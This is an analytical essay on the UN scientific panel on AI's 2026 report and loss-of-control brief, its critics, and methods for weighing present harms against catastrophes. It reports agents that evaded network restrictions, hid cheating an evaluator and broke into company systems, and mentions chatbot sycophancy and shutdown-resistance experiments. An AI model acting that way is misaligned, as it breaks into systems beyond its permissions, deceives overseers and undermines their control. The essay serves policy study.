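According to the panel's disclaimer, the report represents a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point. Members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement with the findings", where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous".

A disclaimer like this lets 40 people from different disciplines and political systems publish quickly. Readers learn that some members disagreed, but not who or about what. IPCC governments can ask for their objections to be recorded, and country advisers to the International AI Safety Report can have theirs noted in a footnote. The UN panel's report contains no minority statement, although the panel's mandate is to document scientific disagreements as well as consensus.

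A week after the panel published its preliminary report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticised it in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They are researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, and Virginia Dignum had sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel. One of their main complaints was that the panel had smoothed over disagreement to present a broad consensus, when its value lay in showing where experts differ. The complaint is fair for the passages on loss of control, but not for those on jobs and growth.

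They also found no explanation of how the panel had selected and ranked its topics. They wrote that frontier AI and catastrophic risk were prominent, while the "distributed harms and structural inequalities" of existing systems were covered in much less depth. They did not doubt the members' integrity, but noted that the emphasis matched the research interests of some of the best-known members. Without a stated method, readers could not tell whether a topic was prominent because it mattered most or because of who was on the panel.

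The complaint about method is correct, because the panel wrote only that it had focused on "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks. The complaint about thin treatment fits the executive summary and the 67 words on bias, but the panel gave whole sections to the unequal distribution of AI and to human rights.

On independence, Tucker and colleagues pointed out that the panel had named its donors without disclosing how much each gave or on what conditions, and had published no declarations of members' interests. The panel does require members to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict. However, its FAQ doesn't explain who reviews the disclosures or when a member must withdraw, both of which the ozone panels' rules cover. The FAQ also doesn't explain how members settle a disagreement or what counts as consensus.

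Their last main point concerns evidence. The panel warned that AI companies largely design the safety tests for their own products, yet many of its claims about what AI can do rely on evidence from developers or people close to them. For example, its boxed account of cyberattack abilities draws on an announcement by Anthropic, which built the model, and a post by Mozilla, whose browser the model had searched for flaws. Outsiders could hardly have produced this evidence, because Anthropic had restricted access to the model, but the panel could have labelled it as company evidence. The International AI Safety Report marks company sources with an asterisk, while the UN panel's reference list has no similar mark.

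The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, criticized the report from the opposite side, calling it a "citation collage" and arguing that nobody can write a politically neutral account of a technology that a handful of billionaires own. The group saw the panel's caution as the fault. That view is hard to reconcile with the mandate governments gave the panel, and a more combative first report might well have lost it the support of some of the 117 governments that backed it.

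### A definition without its makers

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, started from a single paragraph of the report, the definition of AI. Eryk Salvaggio, a researcher at Cambridge, compared it with earlier official definitions:

| Definition | What it includes about the people who build AI |
|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Humans define the objectives, and the system is "designed to operate" with some autonomy |
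| OECD, 2023 | Objectives may be "explicit or implicit", and both earlier phrases are gone |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | The system is "designed" again, but nobody in particular sets its objectives |
| UN panel, 2026 | Systems "perceive, learn and act", with no mention of design or objectives |

He argued that the choice affects how governments assign responsibility. If a chatbot is a product that a company designed to keep people talking, a regulator can ask the company to change it. If it is a thing that perceives and learns, the harm looks more like a natural event. His best example is the panel's statement that chatbots "have developed sycophancy" to prolong conversations. He replied that chatbots did not set out to do this, but that companies trained them on human ratings, which rewarded flattery, and executives released the result.

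He also objected that the panel treated data as a machine's "experience" and so left out the writers and artists who produced it and the low-paid workers who label it. He took climate science as a model because the IPCC has repeatedly attributed global warming to human activity.

Salvaggio is right about the definition and the sentence about sycophancy, but less convincing about the report as a whole. The panel named the dominant suppliers of AI chips and the machines that make them, and wrote that decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms". It described AI persuasion as "engineered, not inevitable". Salvaggio quoted a line in which the panel traced harm mainly to design and deployment decisions. He argued that the rest of the report undermines that line, but a minister who read the section on market concentration would have little doubt about who builds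 AI. The comparison with climate reports also supports him only in part. The IPCC does attribute warming to people, but in 2014 governments removed the figures showing which groups of countries emitted most. No government could have made the UN panel leave companies out of its definition.

### One incident becomes a thematic brief

In July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI listed possible subjects for its briefs, starting with the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance. Its first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, published on 21 September, instead examines an incident involving AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests. Between May and July 2026, the agents got around network restrictions, tried to hide that they had cheated an evaluator, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging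 Face, a company that hosts AI models, without a human directing the individual steps.

The panel gave several reasons for choosing this case. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio said researchers had long warned that three conditions could lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. All three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". Members also argued that such failures can cross national borders and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern, which is a good reason for a UN body to look at them. The panel could draw on accounts published by both companies and an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models.

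The panel issued the brief as an "advance unedited version" while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. The IPCC's procedures could not produce an assessment of a summer's events by September. The timing also meant leaders heard about loss of control, with no comparable paper on abuse images or discrimination. At the end of September, the panel's website still listed only this brief.

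In the press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI counts control as lost when people can no longer dependably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report sets a higher bar, requiring that control be extremely costly or impossible to regain. An incident that engineers halted cannot meet the report's definition, but it might meet the panel's if stopping the agents depended on luck. The panel called the incident a warning of one possible route to loss of control, but did not say that control had been lost. Bengio helped to lead both reviews, yet governments that read both will find two definitions of the same term.

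### What the brief says about likelihood

Members declined to estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. They wrote that some experts consider outcomes such as human extinction plausible while others dismiss them as "highly unlikely", and that no reliable estimate exists. This corrected the July report, which had left out the second group. They added that uncertainty is not evidence that AI systems will stay controllable, and that halting these agents does not show that people could halt more capable ones.

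Both statements are sound, and they resemble the IPCC's position on ice-sheet collapse after 2007. But the IPCC now attaches a confidence level to its statements about ice sheets, and the panel attached none to its findings. The press release includes the sentence "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", a sweeping claim based on one well-documented incident and some related research. Readers cannot tell whether nearly all the members would defend it or only a few.

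### Misalignment or misconduct

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) replied in October with *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They asked why the panel had picked this case from all the harm that AI does, and why it had treated it as a new kind of risk peculiar to agents. They saw a familiar failure of secure design and oversight. They argued that OpenAI had given its agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and left the rules weak, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result and the system "did exactly what it was built to do".

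Tucker and colleagues also objected to the panel's language. The panel had explained that words such as "cheat" and "try" were shorthand for observable behaviour and did not imply a human-like mind. Tucker and colleagues found that it went further, for instance by writing that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward for the benefit of the group. They argued that the text agents produce as they work shows what is plausible given their training, not what they intend. When the panel wrote that "agent activity caused Artifactory to fail" (Artifactory is a program for storing software packages), it left out the company that had set the agents to work. Salvaggio's objection was the same, but here it applies to an actual break-in.

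Tucker and colleagues worried mainly about remedies. The panel noted that civil liability can make companies pay for unsafe conduct, but that AI raises hard questions about what caused a loss, what counts as reasonable care, and losses too large for one firm to cover. Tucker and colleagues thought liability for corporate misbehaviour was already reason enough to act, without relying on a contested story about catastrophe. They noted that competitors had quickly reported failures in their own tests, and took this as hype about how powerful the models were.

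The panel had anticipated part of this. According to the press release, the "default interpretation and immediate lesson" was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. The brief's note on language attributes the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices" about training, evaluation and deployment. Qinghua Lu, a panel member who works on AI engineering, said that safeguards must cover "both the AI itself and the system around it", and that aviation, medicine and cybersecurity already had practices to borrow.

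The two sides agree on more of the facts than their titles suggest. When an agent reaches a fixed goal by a route its makers had forbidden, its behavior is close to what researchers mean by misalignment, and it is also what a careless employer should have expected. The dispute over the agents' written reasoning matters less than it seems, because they broke into the systems whatever that reasoning meant. It does matter for the stronger claim that agents concealed what they were doing or made sacrifices for one another, because that claim rests partly on interpreting the written reasoning.

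The remaining disagreement is whether ordinary care would be enough. If a properly sealed test environment and a real threat of damages would have prevented the break-in, and would keep preventing similar ones as agents improve, then the panel described an ordinary failure too dramatically. Bengio worries that more capable agents may understand the safeguards and plan around them, so that a company could take every reasonable precaution and still fail. This incident cannot settle the question, because OpenAI's precautions fell well short of that standard. Liability also takes effect after the damage, so it suits a break-in at Hugging Face much better than a harm that nobody could compensate.

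Tucker and colleagues have a stronger argument about the choice of case. The incident gave the panel unusually good evidence for a risk that is otherwise hard to observe, which is a sound reason to study it. But for its July report the panel also had documented deaths and estimates of how many children had been abused, and it has not explained why those harms could wait.

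## Which methods would help an AI panel weigh present harms against possible catastrophes

Human extinction had been in the news for weeks when the UN panel published its brief on loss of control in late September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that a resignation post by Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon drew more than 110 million views after he accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The head of Anthropic's alignment science team then put the odds of human extinction within ten years at over 10 per cent. Critics replied that such talk draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing. Ball (2026) made this complaint in the title of *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, and Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, blamed "constant focus on absurd end-of-the-world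 fantasies" for making matters worse.

If discussing possible catastrophes distracts from present harms, a panel that gives a page to loss of control takes attention away from the victims of deepfakes, however carefully it words the page.

### Testing the distraction claim

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this claim on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about present harms and a third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts differed only in content.

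Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely it was and how much it would matter. The catastrophe headlines had these effects:

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's ability to cause catastrophe | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's ability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
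| AI's ability to cause present harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A low P value means that chance alone would seldom produce a change that large, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. The adjusted values account for the large number of hypotheses in the studies.

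The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe and, if anything, slightly more worried about present harms too. The exception was the second study, where worry about present harms fell by 0.42 points, narrowly missing the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger third study did not reproduce this fall, so it may be a fluke, but it is the only result in the direction critics expect, and the paper's title does not reflect it. In every group of the third study, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than catastrophes.

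Participants could score both dangers at ten, whereas a ministry with money for one new team has to choose between them. The experiments also measured the effect of five headlines, not years of coverage. Hoes told the University of Zurich that talking about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to today's problems. That is a fair summary of the data and a narrower claim than the paper's title.

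Later evidence mostly agrees with the experiments. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy groups, tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public and that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. However, they tested which message works, not whether one displaces another. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published three weeks after the Coxon affair, found that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and that 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. The poll cannot show how people would have answered if Coxon had resigned quietly, but there is no sign of a collapse in everyday worry.

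The critics' better argument is about institutions, where one agenda item really can push out another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, points out that Hoes and Gilardi leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. Nobody seems to have tested this the way Hoes and Gilardi tested newspaper readers. By the end of September, the UN panel had published one brief, which was not about children.

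### The case for each priority

The argument for putting present harms first does not depend on the distraction claim. Present harms have victims whom researchers can at least try to count, and a government that passes a law can check two years later whether it helped. A warning about extinction can't be checked this way. Most AI researchers also seem to worry about things other than extinction. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports how 3,718 of them answered the open question "What worries you most about AI?" Malicious use came first, at 10.6 per cent, while bias drew 4.5 per cent and existential risk 3.4 per cent, though another 4 per cent named alignment and control. According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025), the answers date from the summer of 2024, so they predate the agents that broke into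 company systems.

Some critics add that the industry gains from the extinction story, because a company that calls its product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, says the industry imposed the story. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* disputes this reasoning, arguing that ChatGPT explains the boom in AI investment more simply than talk of doom does, and that companies show plenty of concern about immediate harms that could hurt their brands. The paper concedes that executives who resist regulation while offering to regulate themselves could distract from present harms. That possibility is a reason to scrutinize the executives, but it is little evidence about whether the danger is real.

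The case for considering possible catastrophes is that some could be irreversible. Governments learned how to regulate fumigants partly by observing their effects, but they could not learn that way from an outcome that left people permanently unable to correct it. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a 2023 *Nature* editorial against talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", argues that the larger the possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before it deserves serious attention. The weakness of this argument is that a great many possible disasters meet a low probability threshold. Climate scientists can rule out some extreme scenarios on physical grounds, but AI researchers have much less basis for doing so.

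A third group denies that the two sides are competing. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harm AI does to societies now could make later disasters more likely or harder to handle. For example, a country whose citizens no longer believe any recording would struggle to agree on a response to a real emergency. The two kinds of harm can also share a cause. A company hurrying to beat its rivals may both release an image generator without proper filters and test agents on a badly sealed network. In such cases, a remedy such as legal liability or testing before release helps with both.

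This view is right about many causes but less helpful with remedies. Police officers who trace abuse images need different skills from engineers who contain AI agents, and the two teams draw on the same budget. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither framing fits the global South, because talk of existential risk helps to draw investment into a digital economy whose burdens fall on poorer countries, and the usual list of immediate harms does not describe their situation well either.

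### Two harms on one page

According to the same article, a House of Lords committee listed child sexual abuse material among the near-term dangers and said catastrophic risks were less likely but could not be ruled out. An AI panel could present both kinds of risk using methods that the older bodies already have.

It would start with separate columns and no total, as in the burning embers chart. The confidence judgements in this table are only illustrations:

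| | AI-generated abuse images | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Observed so far | 1.2 million children in 11 countries, by one estimate | Agents broke into parts of two companies' systems in 2026 |
| Who bears the harm | Children and their families | Two companies so far; possibly everyone, including people not yet born |
| Unit | Children affected | None agreed |
| Chance of something much worse | Depends on how cheap and common the tools become | Unknown; experts' views run from "highly unlikely" to plausible |
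| Can anyone undo it? | Partly, since copies may keep circulating | Hardly or not at all, on the International AI Safety Report's definition |
| Confidence | High that it happens, low in the total | High that the incident happened, no agreement on what it implies |

Even the first column depends on a choice between counting children and counting images. The estimate covers real children whose pictures somebody altered. A panel that counts children would miss wholly synthetic images, which show no particular child, while one that counts images would give them the same weight as altered pictures of real children.

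Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, tried the alternative, a single scale for all risks. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over five years, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The experts gave their ratings in several rounds and saw one another's reasons. Dangerous capabilities tied with two other risks for the highest average score, 3.49, and false information came fifth with 3.44. These scores were nearly equal even though the experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities and 12.8 per cent for false information.

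The scale also raises the 1995 dispute over the monetary value of a life again. Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. If those two thresholds are equally bad, a life is worth $100,000, the value the IPCC's economists used for people in poor countries. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and they describe the probabilities as experts' beliefs rather than measured frequencies. Their survey is still useful to a panel as evidence of what experts think.

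For loss of control, the panel would then write a storyline of the kind the IPCC uses, with "probability unknown" in its heading. Calling it "low-likelihood" would repeat the IPCC's mistake with ice sheets. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists what AI would have to do much better, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report: plan on its own over long periods, hide its actions, evade oversight, get into real-world systems and resist being shut down. The storyline can give the best evidence for each. The evidence for planning is the length of the software tasks that agents now finish alone. For hiding actions, evading oversight and getting into systems, it is the 2026 break-ins. For resisting shutdown, the nearest evidence is the laboratory experiment with a simulated oversight mechanism.

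The storyline should include, in the same paragraph as that list, the caveat that an agent that slips past a careless test has not shown it could beat defenders who are looking for it. Otherwise, a reader might wrongly conclude that four of the five steps have been completed. The summary should also put the abuse-image figure and the words "probability unknown" in the same table, since readers of the IPCC's sea-level tables tended to use the numbers without the caveats.

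Signed minority statements would come next. Suppose 29 of the UN panel's 40 members accept the sentence "a severe loss of control is plausible within ten years". Eight sign a statement that it would require advances for which they see no evidence, and three sign another that the sentence is too mild. Both groups give their reasons and say what finding would change their minds. A minister would learn in half a minute that the sceptics are a fifth of the panel. Neither AI body has so far disclosed such a figure. Members whose employers or governments dislike a statement may prefer not to sign it, so the panel could print the count and make the names optional.

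The last method is testimony, which people can give about present harms but not about catastrophes that haven't happened. A panel could adapt IPBES's dialogue workshops for adults whose pictures were abused when they were children, with the same rights to correct and withdraw but stricter anonymity. These adults could explain what it is like to know that copies are still out there, which totals don't convey. Their testimony would not show how common the abuse is, so the panel would have to keep it separate from evidence of prevalence.

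No one has lived through a severe loss of control. The closest witnesses are the engineers who dealt with the break-ins, and they can describe a near miss at most. Testimony will therefore tend to make the observed harm more vivid, while a storyline does the same for the possible harm. A panel that used only one of these methods would favor one kind of harm over the other.

### Order, space and the first topic

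These methods don't determine which column the panel should put on the left. Every year, sorting by certainty would put abuse images first, and sorting by the worst possible outcome would put loss of control first. Alphabetical order would vary across the six languages in which the UN publishes.

Giving every chapter equal space can still favour some harms over others, because a harm's share of the report depends on how many chapters the panel divides it into. In a report with seven equal chapters, a single chapter on loss of control gets a seventh of the space. If the panel splits that chapter into three, on deceptive models, runaway agents and the gradual handover of decisions, the subject gets three chapters of nine, or a third of the report. Splitting a chapter on deepfakes by type of victim would instead give more space to present harms.

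If a panel asks experts to rank the subjects, the result depends on how the question is worded. When Saeri and colleagues asked their experts to name their top three concerns, no risk got more than 26.8 per cent. Overreliance on AI came eighth on that list but twentieth when the experts rated severity. A panel could accurately report either ranking as "what experts think matters most", but its headline findings would differ.

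Choosing the first topic is the hardest of the three, since there can be only one. The ozone panels avoid the problem by letting governments set the questions, but governments might steer an AI panel away from their own surveillance programmes. The UN panel could publish two briefs together, one on a harm already under way and one on a possible catastrophe, though both would come out later. Or it could publish its shortlist, with the reasons for each choice, before it starts writing. People could then argue about the reasons instead of guessing at the members' motives, though the choice could still be wrong.

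### Where AI is unlike the climate

Much of the evidence about AI is held by the companies that make it, including how often users ask an image generator for illegal pictures and what an agent did before someone stopped it. For AI agents, outside investigators usually need the company's permission to see this evidence. The ozone panels also relied on industry's engineers, but they could check companies' reports against atmospheric measurements, which anyone with the right instruments can make. Marking company sources with an asterisk tells readers where a claim came from, but it doesn't reveal the claims a company chose not to publish.

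A yearly cycle would also be too short for the four workshops with affected communities that a full IPBES assessment holds. An AI panel might manage one workshop a year, on a different harm each time, and reuse the record. Short cycles also make it harder to tell whether results changed because the world changed or because the method did, as happened when the colours on the burning embers chart moved. The panel could partly address this by running the previous year's evidence through the new method and printing both results.

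The lack of a physical model matters most for the storyline. Glaciologists disagree about how fast West Antarctica will lose its ice, but they know roughly how much ice there is and can check their estimates against sea levels in the distant past. In 2021 the IPCC combined several methods into one wide range. An AI panel that tried this would have to combine the 21.5 per cent from Saeri and colleagues with forecasting tournaments that gave between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent for a catastrophe by 2030. The highest of these figures is about 2,000 times the lowest. Much of the gap comes from definitions, since one of the tournaments counted only disasters that kill around 800 million people. A panel could at least set one definition and one date before asking for estimates, and then publish the spread without an average.

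The line between observed and speculative harms also moved during 2026. In February the International AI Safety Report judged that current systems could not cause a loss of control. By September the UN panel was writing about real break-ins by AI agents. A report divided into "present harms" and "future risks" would have had to move these break-ins from the second part to the first between editions, and explain why the rest of loss of control stayed in the second. It is simpler to sort the evidence by labelling each link in a storyline as observed in the world, observed in a laboratory or inferred, with a date. The same labels work for abuse images, where the link from a picture to later blackmail might be documented in one country and only suspected in another.

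### Three published plans

The most detailed proposal for panel procedure came from Oxford, before the General Assembly had settled the UN panel's design. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, proposed that independent experts write the yearly report and a council of 40 governments review it. Any government could record its dissent in a footnote. The council would need two-thirds of its members to change the experts' wording, or to approve the report if it could not reach consensus.

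With 40 governments, a two-thirds majority would be 27. A single delegation could not hold up a sentence, as one can at the IPCC, and the handful of objectors who Robert Watson says blocked the summary of the 2025 *Global Environment Outlook* could only have added footnotes. But the voting rule would threaten passages on present harms more than passages on catastrophes, because many governments have a policy of surveillance and none has a policy of losing control of AI. If 27 governments disliked a passage on surveillance, they could vote it out over the experts' objections. Fourteen could also block approval of the whole report. The provision for footnotes is much better than the voting rule.

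The Assembly chose 40 individual experts and no government council, so the voting rules cannot be used, but two smaller ideas still could be. Morse and colleagues wanted the experts to adopt a norm of including "all credible positions", which the UN panel could do immediately, though someone would still have to judge which positions are credible. They also proposed advisory councils for industry and for civil society, each with the right to add a footnote if its members agree unanimously. Unanimity would be easier for companies that all oppose the same liability rule than for campaigners, who seldom agree. A lower threshold, with the supporting members named, would be fairer. The four working groups they proposed would not separate the harms in the worked example, because one group would cover both malicious use and loss of control.

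In *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, a policy brief from the United Nations University, Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) address speed by suggesting that short, targeted reviews accompany the broad yearly report, which is close to what the UN panel now does with its briefs. They also want to include social science, local knowledge and private-sector knowledge, without conflicts of interest. They warn that companies' knowledge may be difficult to access but don't propose a way to get it. One cheap option is for the panel to send every large developer the same written questions each year and publish the answers and the names of those that did not reply. The ozone panels' rules on declaring interests and leaving discussions would cover the companies' experts.

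Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, who co-wrote that brief, had more specifically suggested in The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* that the panel use a method it could repeat every year, because otherwise nobody could tell whether policies were working. She described four models the UN already uses. It can assess a risk globally, as the IPCC does, or country by country, as famine monitors do. It can also ask countries to assess themselves and report back, as in nuclear safety, or collect data for others to analyse. She expected the panel to start with the global model and add national assessments later, perhaps through the observatories the OECD and UNESCO already run.

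National reporting suits child abuse images because police forces and hotlines work country by country. It is a poor fit for loss of control over AI, since the relevant incidents happen inside a few companies, most of them American, and the United States voted against appointing the panel. Even for abuse images, yearly totals are hard to compare because a country that opens a hotline will report more cases the following year. The panel would have to publish the number of countries that count cases alongside the number of children they counted.
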